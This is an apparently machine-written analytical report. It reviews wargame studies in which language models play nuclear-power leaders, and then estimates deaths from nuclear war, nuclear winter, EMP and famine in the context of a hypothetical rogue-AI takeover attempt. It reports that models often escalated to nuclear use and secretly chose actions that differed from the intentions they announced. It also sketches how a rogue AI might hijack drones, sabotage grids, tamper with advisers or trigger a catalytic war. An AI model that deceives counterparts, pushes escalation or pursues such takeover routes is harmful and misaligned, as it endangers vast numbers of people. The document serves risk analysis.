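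In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's action. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both models acted at the same time. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

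The best-known result is that 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) involved tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets rather than cities. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use.

However, the share of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon may be somewhat below 95 percent. Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the actions above that level are threats. One is a threat to destroy the enemy's cities, and the other is a final warning before doing so. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

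The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical strike or higher | Threat to cities or higher | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models treated a limited nuclear strike very differently from all-out nuclear war, which they reached only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing tactical strikes in one case and a final warning in the other, because the game escalated both choices to all-out war.

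Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. After a move at any nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. That figure includes responses to signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. For moves at the tactical level or above, the paper gives 18 percent in its main text and 14 percent in an appendix. The appendix figure comes from only 28 moves, so neither number is precise. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

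Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached the tactical level in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. The result is still worrying, because a takeover attempt could easily create deadlines. Officials might believe they had until midnight to stop an AI from spreading beyond their reach, and tell their AI adviser so.

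### Instructions and scoring

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. A model gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and it won by gaining enough territory or by holding more when time ran out. Deaths did not count towards the result. The instructions for one scenario included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". A model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario may simply have been playing the game well.

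The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. But the rules make it hard to say how often the same models would recommend nuclear use to a real president, who would care about millions of deaths.

Elbaum and Panter found that a small change in instructions can make a model escalate much less. Using one small model, Mistral 7B, they repeated the peaceful-start version of the game by Rivera and colleagues. When they added fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random, without changing the instructions, cut the score by 48 percent.

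They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since it used one weak model and ten runs of each version, and did not test Payne's models or his game. If a few calming words can more than halve the escalation score, a frightened official who tells the model that China has just attacked might raise it, though they did not test this.

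### How much this applies to a takeover attempt

None of these games included a rogue AI as a third party. They may exaggerate the pressure to escalate, because in Payne's game one side could gain only what the other lost, and the leaders had no common enemy to unite against. They may also understate it, because players in both the human and the AI games knew who their opponent was, while real governments might have to guess.

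Of these games, Payne's simulated accidents come closest to the effect of a rogue AI. A leader sees a hostile act that the other leader did not choose, and can't tell that it was unintended. An AI using hijacked drones could put a real government in the same position. The accidents produced two of the three full strategic wars, but in both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action. This fits the idea that unintended acts are most dangerous when a crisis is already severe.

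These results don't show that AI is ten times more likely than people to use nuclear weapons, because the human teams wrote one plan for each crisis, while the models had up to 40 turns in which to escalate against an opponent that was escalating too. Payne cites a fairer comparison, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that put people and models through the same simulated conflict between the United States and China, and says the models were significantly more aggressive than the human experts.

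The models in these games made the decisions themselves, and no government is proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. An AI adviser could still do harm by making a nuclear strike sound like a normal option, but the effect would depend on how people responded. In one of the human games, a team removed its own head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons, and a cabinet might treat an aggressive AI the same way. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experiments on how AI influences people making hard decisions.

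Leaders facing a takeover attempt might also stop using AI advisers. They would have little reason to trust a system closely related to the one attacking them, and they might not know whether the attacker had tampered with it.

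## How many people would a nuclear war kill?

The number of deaths would depend mostly on how many weapons exploded over cities. Published estimates range from under a million for one bomb to more than five billion for a full war between the United States and Russia. Some estimates cover only direct deaths from blast, heat, fire and radiation, while the largest include people who would starve later, mostly in countries that no bomb had hit.

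### Direct deaths in South Asia

Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe*, estimate that a single 15-kiloton bomb could kill about 700,000 people and injure another 300,000 if it exploded in the air over the most crowded urban area in Pakistan. Such a bomb has the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT and is about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. A 100-kiloton bomb over the same area could kill roughly 2 million people and injure 1.5 million. The numbers for large Indian cities are similar.

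These figures come from combining a population map with a curve, based on what happened at Hiroshima, that gives the chance of dying at each distance from the explosion. The same method was then applied to a week-long war in 2025.

In this scenario, terrorists kill many members of India's government. Both countries mobilise, Indian tanks cross the border, and Pakistan uses ten small nuclear weapons against them on its own soil. By the fourth day both sides are attacking cities, and by the end of the week 150 weapons have exploded over urban areas in India and 100 over urban areas in Pakistan. This is arguably a catalytic war, since a third party starts it. An AI attack that killed Indian leaders could have the same effect if India blamed Pakistan.

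About 50 million people would die directly if all the weapons used on cities had a yield of 15 kilotons, almost 100 million at 50 kilotons, and about 125 million at 100 kilotons. The toll grows more slowly than the yield because a bigger bomb also reaches thinly populated suburbs.

These totals leave out fallout. Toon and colleagues assume that every bomb aimed at a city explodes in the air, which spreads the blast widely but throws up little radioactive dust. Bombs that exploded on the ground, perhaps to destroy buried military sites, would throw up much more dust. Toon and colleagues say that fallout could kill more people than all the explosions over cities.

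However, the scenario requires more weapons than the two countries seem to have. Toon and colleagues assumed that each would have 250 by 2025, but the Federation of American Scientists now estimates 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. In the scenario, Pakistan detonates 210, including those it uses on battlefields and remote bases. A war today would probably involve fewer explosions but still kill tens of millions of people if both sides attacked cities.

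### Direct deaths in a war between the United States and Russia

In *Plan A*, a simulation by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills 34.1 million people and injures 57.4 million within the first few hours (International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons [ICAN], 2019). The often-quoted figure of more than 90 million counts the dead and the injured together.

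The Princeton researchers estimated which weapons each side would fire at which targets, and in what order. They calculated the casualties with NUKEMAP, an online tool that Wellerstein built. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the war grows out of a dispute between Russia and NATO, the American-led military alliance. Russia fires a nuclear warning shot from near Kaliningrad, and NATO answers with a single strike. Both sides then use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, later against each other's strategic forces, and finally against cities.

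The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* reports 2.6 million immediate casualties in the first three hours. That is less than 3 percent of the final total, so nearly all the harm comes later, after a point when leaders might still have stopped.

The 34 million deaths are a low estimate for a war of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *Plan A* (2020) notes that the collapse of medical systems, fallout and a possible nuclear winter would add to the toll. If half of the injured died because no hospital could treat them, it would rise to about 63 million. The simulation was meant to show how a conventional war could turn into a global nuclear one. Alexander Glaser, one of the researchers, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that it was not a forecast or the most likely outcome of a war.

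### From soot to starvation

The figure of more than five billion comes from a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University, who published it in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. Five of the ten authors, including Toon, had also worked on the 2019 study, so the two studies are not independent. The Rutgers-led team examined nuclear winter, the global cooling caused by soot that burning cities send into the upper atmosphere. They measured the soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

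To estimate how much soot a nuclear war would produce, Toon and colleagues assume that a 15-kiloton bomb sets fire to 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima by one estimate, and that the area grows in proportion to the yield. They assume there are 11,000 kilograms of flammable material, such as building materials, furniture and fuel, for each person living there. They also assume that all of it burns, that soot makes up 2 percent of the burned mass, and that rain removes a fifth of the soot on its way up, which leaves 176 kilograms of soot per person. Sunlight warms the soot, and most of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it can stay for years. Every famine estimate depends on how much soot would get that high, which other scientists dispute.

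The Rutgers team fed six amounts of soot into a climate model. Soot blocks sunlight, which makes the surface colder and reduces rainfall. Over farmland, the average temperature falls by up to 1.5°C in the smallest case and 14.8°C in the largest. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler in the last ice age than it is now. In the model, the cooling peaks within one to two years and lasts for more than a decade.

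A crop model then estimates how maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat would respond. In the 5 Tg case, the world gets 7 percent fewer calories from these crops over the first five years, which would be a bigger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. The loss reaches about 50 percent in the 47 Tg case. In the 150 Tg case, it is around 90 percent three to four years after the war. A fisheries model estimates smaller losses at sea, but fish provide too few calories to make up for the lost crops.

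To estimate deaths from lost harvests, the team calculated how much food each country would have in the second year. They assumed that other crops would decline as much as the four they had modelled, and that meat and milk would decline with the supply of grass and feed. They also assumed that each country would give 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could and nothing to anyone else. They counted everyone who got nothing as starving to death by the end of the second year.

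| Soot (Tg) | War | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 2008 arsenals | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
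| 47 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | United States, Russia and their allies, and China | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

Adding the direct-death and famine columns would count many people twice, because the team calculated the famine for the full 2010 population of 6.7 billion, without first removing anyone the bombs had killed. In the 150 Tg case, the United States, Russia and China each lose about 99 percent of their food, so almost everyone there is already counted as starving, including the people who died in the explosions. The combined toll would be between 5.34 billion and 5.7 billion, and probably near the lower figure, which is about 80 percent of the 2010 population.

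The estimate that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan comes from the two cases above 30 Tg, which both assume 100-kiloton weapons. Toon and colleagues estimate from the countries' 1998 tests that current yields are 5 to 12 kilotons for Pakistan and 12 to 40 for India, although they think much larger ones are possible. The 47 Tg case also requires 500 weapons, and the two countries now have about 360. The 16 Tg case, in which nearly a billion people starve, is closer to their known capabilities, but even that assumes 250 weapons used on cities alone.

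The largest case has similar problems. It assumes that 4,400 weapons explode, all of them over urban areas. SIPRI estimates that all nine nuclear states together have 4,012 deployed. The number of weapons and the choice of targets help explain why the case's 360 million direct deaths are more than ten times the number in Plan A. It also covers attacks on seven countries, including China and Japan. However, it assumes a lower yield than the average in real arsenals, so fewer real weapons could do the same damage.

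### The assumptions behind the famine figures

The estimates for the smaller wars depend most on the assumption that countries stop trading food. The Rutgers team expects exporters to keep their harvests for themselves. But it also calculates that ending trade in 2010 would have left about 5 percent of people, or around 350 million, without enough food even if there had been no war. That is more than the 255 million who starve in the 5 Tg case.

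The number is lower in the 5 Tg case because the table also assumes that people eat half of the grain that would otherwise feed animals. With that change, the United States would have 71 percent more food calories than in 2010, despite the cooling. The world as a whole would also have more food than before, but the 255 million would starve because the food would not be in the countries where they live.

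Even after a bigger regional war, the 47 Tg case, the team finds that there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain grown for animals, wasted nothing at home, and divided the world's food equally. Under the assumptions in the table, the same war leaves 2.5 billion people without food, so the toll of a regional war would depend heavily on what governments did afterwards. Equal sharing across the whole world is very unlikely, and would be harder still if a takeover attempt had damaged ports, payment systems and communications.

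Better sharing could not prevent mass starvation in the 150 Tg case, because the world would have 77 percent fewer calories than in 2010. Eating all the food that households now throw away would only reduce the number of people starving from 5.34 billion to 5.08 billion. Australia is one of the few countries that avoid mass starvation in the model, because its wheat does fairly well, but the team points out that hungry refugees would probably go there.

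Many of the people who starve after a regional war live far from the fighting. In the 27 Tg case, Russia loses 81 percent of its food and China 60 percent, while India has 3 percent more than in 2010 and Pakistan has 22 percent more. The cooling does most harm at higher latitudes, where summers are already short. The figures for India and Pakistan include only the effects of soot, not the ruined roads, contaminated fields and other damage that hundreds of nuclear explosions would do to farming.

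The team also assumes that people eat all stored food in the first year, although rationing could make it last longer. In the model, nobody switches to hardier crops, builds greenhouses or produces food that needs little sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria. These assumptions make the estimates too high. But the model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, stronger ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, which would make harvests worse. And a real government would be unlikely to divide food so precisely that nobody ate more than they needed to survive.

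### Deaths from a failed power grid

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would kill few people at once, and it would not start the kind of city fires that produce a nuclear winter. The deaths would come later, if the pulse shut down the power grid and people lost water, medicine and food deliveries.

An often repeated claim is that up to 90 percent of Americans could die after an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack. The claim is linked to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat, but its earliest clear source is an exchange about a novel. The exchange took place at a House Committee on Armed Services hearing in July 2008, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy of *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon explodes high above Nebraska and 90 percent of the American population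 is dead a year later. He asked whether this was realistic.

William Graham, who chaired the commission, replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure when most of them could not provide their own food. He added that about 30 million people, or ten percent of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

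Graham's answer was a rough estimate of how many people the country could support without modern infrastructure. He did not describe any model of how long the power would be off, how much food people had stored, or how many would die each month. For 90 percent to die within a year, most of the grid would have to stay down despite attempts to repair it, and other countries would have to send little help.

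People soon made the claim without mentioning the novel. Pry (2014), in *Electromagnetic Pulse*, told a House subcommittee that an EMP attack or an extreme solar storm could kill "9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. Pry (2015), in *The EMP Threat*, changed the figure to "up to 9 of 10". In October 2017 Pry, by then the commission's chief of staff, and its chairman submitted a joint statement to Congress, *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* (Graham and Pry, 2017), which called such an attack an existential threat. The Washington Examiner repeated the figure in a 2017 headline, *Congress warned North Korean EMP attack would kill ‘90% of all Americans’*, and reported a warning that the grid could be down indefinitely.

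Some of the reasoning behind the fear is sound. Graham told the 2008 hearing that engineers had restored power within two days of a huge blackout in the northeastern United States in 2003 because the grid's protective equipment had worked. A pulse could destroy that equipment, and then large transformers might burn out too. Bartlett said buying replacements from abroad would take about a year and a half. Graham agreed that a typical city had about three days' supply of food.

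But these points show that a long blackout would be very dangerous, not that nine in ten people would die. Graham himself told the hearing that the country could reduce the danger at a reasonable cost.

The death toll could range from small, if engineers restored most of the power within days, to tens of millions or more, if large areas went without it for months. That range is a guess, because nobody has tested a pulse on a modern grid. An attack during a takeover attempt would probably be worse than the one Graham had in mind. By the arithmetic in Vermeer's paper, a government trying to disable an AI across the whole United States might need about 80 explosions. The AI might already have damaged the grid or might interfere with repairs, and other countries might be too badly hit to send help.

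### Matching the routes to sizes of war

No published study estimates the size of a nuclear war set off by a takeover attempt. The table matches possible outcomes to the closest available estimates. The matches are inferences and don't show how likely each outcome is.

| Outcome | How a takeover attempt might lead to it | Direct deaths | Later deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEMP explosions only | A government tries to disable the AI's electronics, and no other state retaliates | Few | Unknown, possibly tens of millions or more |
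| One nuclear strike on a city | A government attacks the AI there or hits the city by mistake, and the fighting stops | 0.7 to 2 million in a very crowded city | Fallout, but probably no global famine |
| Regional war | India and Pakistan blame each other for the AI's attacks | 27 to 164 million | 255 million to 2.5 billion |
| Full US-Russian war | A false warning, or retaliation for a HEMP attack | 34 to 360 million | Up to about 5 billion |

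One strike on a city would be very unlikely to cause a famine. In the India and Pakistan scenario with 100-kiloton weapons, each explosion adds about 0.15 Tg of soot on average, far less than the 5 Tg in the smallest war the Rutgers team modelled. A strike on a remote data centre would kill far fewer people than one on the middle of a city.

A false warning of a large attack would be much less likely to end in a single strike, because leaders who feared losing their missiles would have little reason to fire only one. If the United States or Russia believed a false warning like those of 1979 and 1980, which showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, its response could immediately start a war as large as those near the bottom of the table.

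These estimates don't cover a war between only the United States and China, although the American players in RAND's exercises suspected China. The Rutgers team's largest scenario includes attacks on China, but only as part of a much bigger war. China has more warheads than India and Pakistan together but far fewer than Russia. If both sides attacked cities, the death toll might fall between those of the regional war and the full US-Russian war, but this is a guess. The toll would depend heavily on how many warheads the United States used.

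## How reliable are the estimates of billions of deaths from nuclear winter?

The estimate that more than five billion people could starve depends on a long series of calculations, from the number of weapons that hit cities to the way people respond to failed harvests. The early calculations multiply several quantities to estimate the amount of soot, so moderate errors can combine into a very large one. If four of those quantities were each twice their true value, the soot estimate would be 16 times too high.

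The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, covers most of this chain. Its committee had access to classified work on the fires but did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. The report gives no death toll. The committee says nobody has the data or models to predict precisely how a particular nuclear war would affect society, and it finds relatively large uncertainty about the fires and the human response.

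### How many weapons would hit cities

In the Rutgers team's largest scenario, 4,400 weapons explode over urban areas. Far fewer weapons hit cities in the four nuclear war scenarios that the National Academies committee proposes for future studies to model.

| War | Warheads used | In or near cities |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 |
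| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 |
| A single demonstration strike | 1 | 0 |

The committee assumes that governments would aim mainly at military targets, most of them outside cities, and would use about half their weapons, with others held in reserve or under repair. It does not say how likely each war is, and it warns that the real number of explosions could be less than half its figure or more than double it.

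These assumptions seem reasonable for an American or Russian launch on a false warning, because the missiles would probably follow existing war plans. They fit India and Pakistan less well. A country with a small arsenal deters its enemies largely by threatening their cities, and Toon and colleagues model a war between the two in which 250 weapons explode over urban areas.

### How much would burn

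A city's fuel load is the weight of burnable material on each square metre of ground. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, used very different fuel loads when they simulated fires after a war between India and Pakistan. The Los Alamos study is Reisner and colleagues (2018), *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, and the Livermore study is Wagman and colleagues (2020), *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. The table compares their figures with estimates for real cities that the National Academies collected.

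| City or simulation | Fuel load (kg per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos simulation | About 10 |
| American cities, on average | 14 to 21 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 39 |
| Hamburg, 1943 | 146 to 195 |
| Livermore simulation of dense cities | 160 |

The fuel load matters partly because a heavy one makes a firestorm more likely. In a firestorm, many fires merge and draw in air from every side, and a strong column of hot air carries the smoke upwards. Nearly all the combustible material burns. The usual criteria are a fuel load of about 40 kilograms per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel figure is the estimate for Hiroshima, so it is not a well-tested threshold. With less fuel or more wind, a conflagration is more likely, in which a fire front moves across the city. Researchers have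 usually assumed that smoke from a conflagration stays lower, though recent wildfires cast some doubt on that.

Many climate studies assume that every bomb starts a mass fire, which the committee thinks is unlikely. The fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area that burned at Hiroshima, although the Nagasaki bomb was more powerful. Hills may have shielded parts of the city from the heat, and there may have been less to burn. In a modern city, collapsing concrete could bury furniture and timber before they caught fire. But the blast would also break gas pipes, which would start new fires, and water mains, which would make fires harder to put out.

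The 11,000 kilograms of fuel per resident that Toon and colleagues assume began as an estimate for the developed world. A later study of Washington, D.C. found between 3,200 and 37,900 kilograms per person, depending on land use. A crowded, poor district of Karachi might hold much less fuel per person than an American suburb, in which case the 11,000-kilogram figure would overstate the fires in that district. This is a guess, because the committee found that nobody has measured urban fuel well in most of the world.

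### How much soot the fires would make

Toon and colleagues assume that 2 percent of the burned mass becomes soot, or 20 grams per kilogram. Most of the measurements that the committee collected are lower. Burning buildings produce about 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram, burning rubbish 1.4 and forest fires 0.5. Burning oil produces far more, with measurements of 39 and 53 grams from the Deepwater Horizon spill. A refinery or fuel depot could therefore raise a city's average, but 20 grams still looks high for ordinary streets.

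A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. It adjusts the Rutgers team's soot totals using the yield exploding in or near cities in the committee's scenarios, the soot per kilogram from burning buildings, or both. The committee did not make this calculation.

| Assumptions | US-Russian war (Tg of soot) | India-Pakistan war (Tg of soot) |
|---|---|---|
| The Rutgers team's | 150 | 16 |
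| Fewer explosions in cities | 30 | 1.7 |
| Less soot per kilogram | 58 | 6 |
| Both changes | 12 | 0.7 |

The bottom row is probably too low, because a country attacking fewer urban targets might choose the densest ones, and the calculation leaves out fires outside cities. Even so, on the Rutgers team's own famine figures, 12 Tg would leave between 255 million and 926 million people without food, rather than 5.34 billion. The regional war would produce much less soot than the smallest case the team modelled. Someone could therefore accept all of the team's work on climate and crops and still think its largest death tolls are several times too high.

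### How high the smoke would rise

Soot that stays below the stratosphere lasts only around a week, according to the National Academies. Wildfires worldwide emit roughly 2 to 4 Tg of soot a year, close to the 5 Tg in the smallest war in the Rutgers table, but they don't cause a global winter because most of their smoke never reaches the stratosphere.

The modern dispute began with Robock and colleagues (2007), *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. They simulated a war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploded over subtropical cities, and found that sunlight heated the smoke and made it rise high enough to cool the climate for years. They concluded that even a regional war could threaten the world's food supply.

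Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled the same kind of war, but simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the smoke would start. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke over the first 40 minutes, then fed the results into a climate model. In the more intense of their two main simulations, 100 fires made 3.69 Tg of soot, but only roughly 0.2 Tg rose above 12 kilometres, about a twenty-fifth of the 5 Tg in the earlier work. The team found limited, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

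The two groups' soot totals are fairly close, but they imply very different amounts of burned fuel. The National Academies point out that the Los Alamos team turned all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot, which is 50 times the rate that Toon and colleagues use. At the Los Alamos rate, 3.69 Tg of soot implies that less than 4 million tonnes of fuel burned. At Toon and colleagues' rate of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, producing 5 Tg takes 250 million tonnes. That is a nearly 70-fold difference, and a fire with so much less fuel would give off much less heat to lift its smoke.

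Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen, another co-author of the Rutgers famine study, published a critical comment in 2019. They said the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb instead of a dense city, with too little fuel and too much wind. The simulation used dry air, so it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. That heat would push smoke higher. They also thought 40 minutes was too short a time to simulate, and that the team had simulated the wrong kind of fire, because no firestorm formed.

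Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019), in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, answered that their wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was already below the limit for a firestorm. They also ran new simulations with more fuel, one near the usual firestorm threshold of 40 kilograms per square metre and another at more than 700. Only a small share of the material burned at the highest load, and they still did not find much more soot reaching great heights. They accepted that the role of moisture needed more work.

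Later simulations reviewed by the National Academies show that condensing water can raise a smoke plume by several kilometres. The water can also form rain that washes soot out. Toon and colleagues estimate that this removes a fifth of the soot, but the National Academies committee calls the removal a major unknown.

Observations confirm that sunlight can lift smoke, which is the second stage of its journey. After the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020, satellites tracked smoke that rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months as the sun warmed it. A fire simulation that covers 40 minutes cannot capture this rise, but a climate model that takes over afterwards can. The smoke only rises this way if it starts high enough that rain doesn't remove it first.

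The results from Wagman and colleagues at Livermore help explain why the other two groups disagree. When they used about the same fuel load as Los Alamos, the smoke stayed low and had no lasting effect on the global climate. When they assumed 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre and that all of it burned, the smoke rose much higher. ZME Science reported that the planet would then cool by 1 to 1.5°C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

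*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the two original positions and notes that Los Alamos designed the first nuclear weapons. A reader might suspect a weapons laboratory of playing down nuclear winter, or scientists who have campaigned against nuclear weapons of exaggerating it. The first suspicion is less persuasive because Livermore, also a weapons laboratory, found serious cooling when it assumed dense fuel.

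The Los Alamos fuel load seems too low for a whole war, since it is below the average for an American city and very low for a crowded centre. Treating every target like wartime Hamburg seems too pessimistic. Some bombs would probably start firestorms and many would not. Nobody knows the proportion, which could determine whether the result is a cold year or two or a worldwide famine.

### How long the soot would stay

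Wagman and colleagues found that even with dense fuel, the effects of a regional war would last about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. A shorter winter would kill fewer people, since food stores and emergency measures would have to cover fewer bad harvests.

Other evidence suggests that soot might stay up longer than it does in some models. The National Academies note that the atmospheric model used in several nuclear winter studies moves air out of many parts of the stratosphere faster than measurements suggest. Most studies model only black soot, but real smoke also contains other carbon compounds that coat the soot particles and change how they absorb sunlight and how easily rain removes them. Nobody yet knows whether including these compounds would raise or lower the estimated death toll.

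The effects could also outlast the soot. The oceans would cool slowly and might stay cold for decades, and sea ice could spread and reflect sunlight. The committee warns that estimates of the ocean's response rely on a single climate model.

### What the cold would do to crops

Researchers agree more about crops than about fires. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025), Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University simulated maize at more than 38,000 places, using a different crop model from the Rutgers team's. About 5 Tg of soot cut the world's annual maize harvest by 7 percent, and about 165 Tg cut it by 80 percent. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light some years later, which could raise the worst loss to 87 percent.

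These results are close to the Rutgers team's losses of 7 and about 90 percent, but both teams started from an assumed amount of soot. Their agreement makes the link from soot to hunger more believable, but it doesn't show whether a war would put 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. That amount has become a standard assumption in studies of a full-scale war, and researchers have studied smaller amounts much less.

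Both crop models also extrapolate well beyond anything observed. Scientists have spent decades studying how farms respond to gradual warming, but very little time studying sudden cooling. The National Academies committee warns that reversing the results of warming studies would not give accurate predictions. Farmers would have no time to adjust before the first bad summer.

### Whether better estimates are coming

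The committee wants several groups to run their models on the same wars and fires, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the inputs and how much from the models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases.

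The United Nations is preparing its own study of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel in December 2024, and its 21 experts work in fields from atmospheric science to public health (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). Unlike the American committee, the panel will cover radiation. It first met in September 2025 and consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026 (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). The panel has not yet published its findings, and its report is due in 2027.

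### Whether people could adapt

The simplest measures would be to ration food from the first day, save part of the existing stocks for the coldest years and stop feeding grain to livestock. If food were also shared equally and none were wasted, these measures could in theory save all 2.5 billion people who starve in the Rutgers team's 47 Tg case. In the 150 Tg case, the world would also need new sources of food.

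The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group, works mainly on finding those sources. It studies what it calls resilient foods, which depend less on a normal climate. ALLFED's *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* uses a model to find the best use of the available food in the 150 Tg case, with and without international trade. The options include rationing, storage, cold-tolerant crops, and protein from methane-eating bacteria.

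In theory, production of some of these foods could expand quickly. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn et al., 2024) estimates that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Seaweed could grow better after a worse war, because colder surface water would mix more with the water below and bring up nutrients. But people could eat only part of the harvest directly, and the rest would have to replace animal feed and biofuel. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez et al., 2022) estimates that factories making protein from methane could supply 7 to 11 percent of the world's protein needs after a year if they were built around the clock.

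Farmers might also plant potatoes or barley where they now grow maize, or sow varieties that ripen in a shorter season. Shi and colleagues found that better-suited varieties of maize could raise production by about 10 percent compared with doing nothing. They suggest preparing kits of suitable seeds for each region in advance, because nobody could breed and distribute enough of them after a war started.

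For each tenth of the world's minimum food needs that such measures supplied, they could keep at most roughly 800 million people alive, provided the food reached them. Trade is the part most likely to fail, but if it kept working after a war that put 5 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, the world's food supply might fall by only a few percent.

ALLFED's calculations show what is physically possible, but real governments might do much worse. Governments would have to requisition grain, slaughter herds and build thousands of seaweed farms while their citizens were cold, frightened and possibly at war. The National Academies expect human behaviour to have a very large effect, with hoarding and unrest worsening the famine and cooperation easing it. The Rutgers team's assumption that people adapt little seems too pessimistic as a prediction, but there is no evidence from a comparable disaster to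 show by how much.

### Adapting while an AI is still fighting

Most of this research assumes that the war is over and that governments can focus on feeding people. After a takeover attempt, a rogue AI might still control parts of the power grid or interfere with ports, factories and payments. No study of adaptation covers this situation, so what follows is inference.

The measures that depend on industry would suffer most. A methane protein plant needs gas, electricity, steel tanks and computer controls. Seaweed farming needs less advanced equipment, but still a huge amount of rope and many boats. Trade needs ships, fuel and some way to pay, and exporters would have even more reason to keep their grain if they did not trust the requests they received.

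Rationing would survive better. Britain ran a national system with paper books during the Second World War, and a village can divide its grain without any network. People could also slaughter livestock and eat their feed. These local measures would save many lives in places that still had food, as much of the American Midwest would after a regional war in Asia, but they would do little for a city in the Middle East or Africa that depends on imported wheat.

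Losing infrastructure would also cut harvests directly. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that if the world lost its electricity and industry with no change in the climate, yields of the main crops would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers used up their stocks of fuel and fertiliser, and by 35 to 48 percent after that. A takeover attempt might cause part of this damage before a nuclear war began, in which case nuclear winter would reduce harvests that were already poor.

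The two losses would overlap in the far north, where a field too cold for wheat would produce nothing with or without fertiliser. But in the tropics, where the cold would do less harm, losing fuel and fertiliser could remove much of the food that survives in the models. For a given amount of soot, a war during a takeover attempt could therefore kill more people than the same war at another time.

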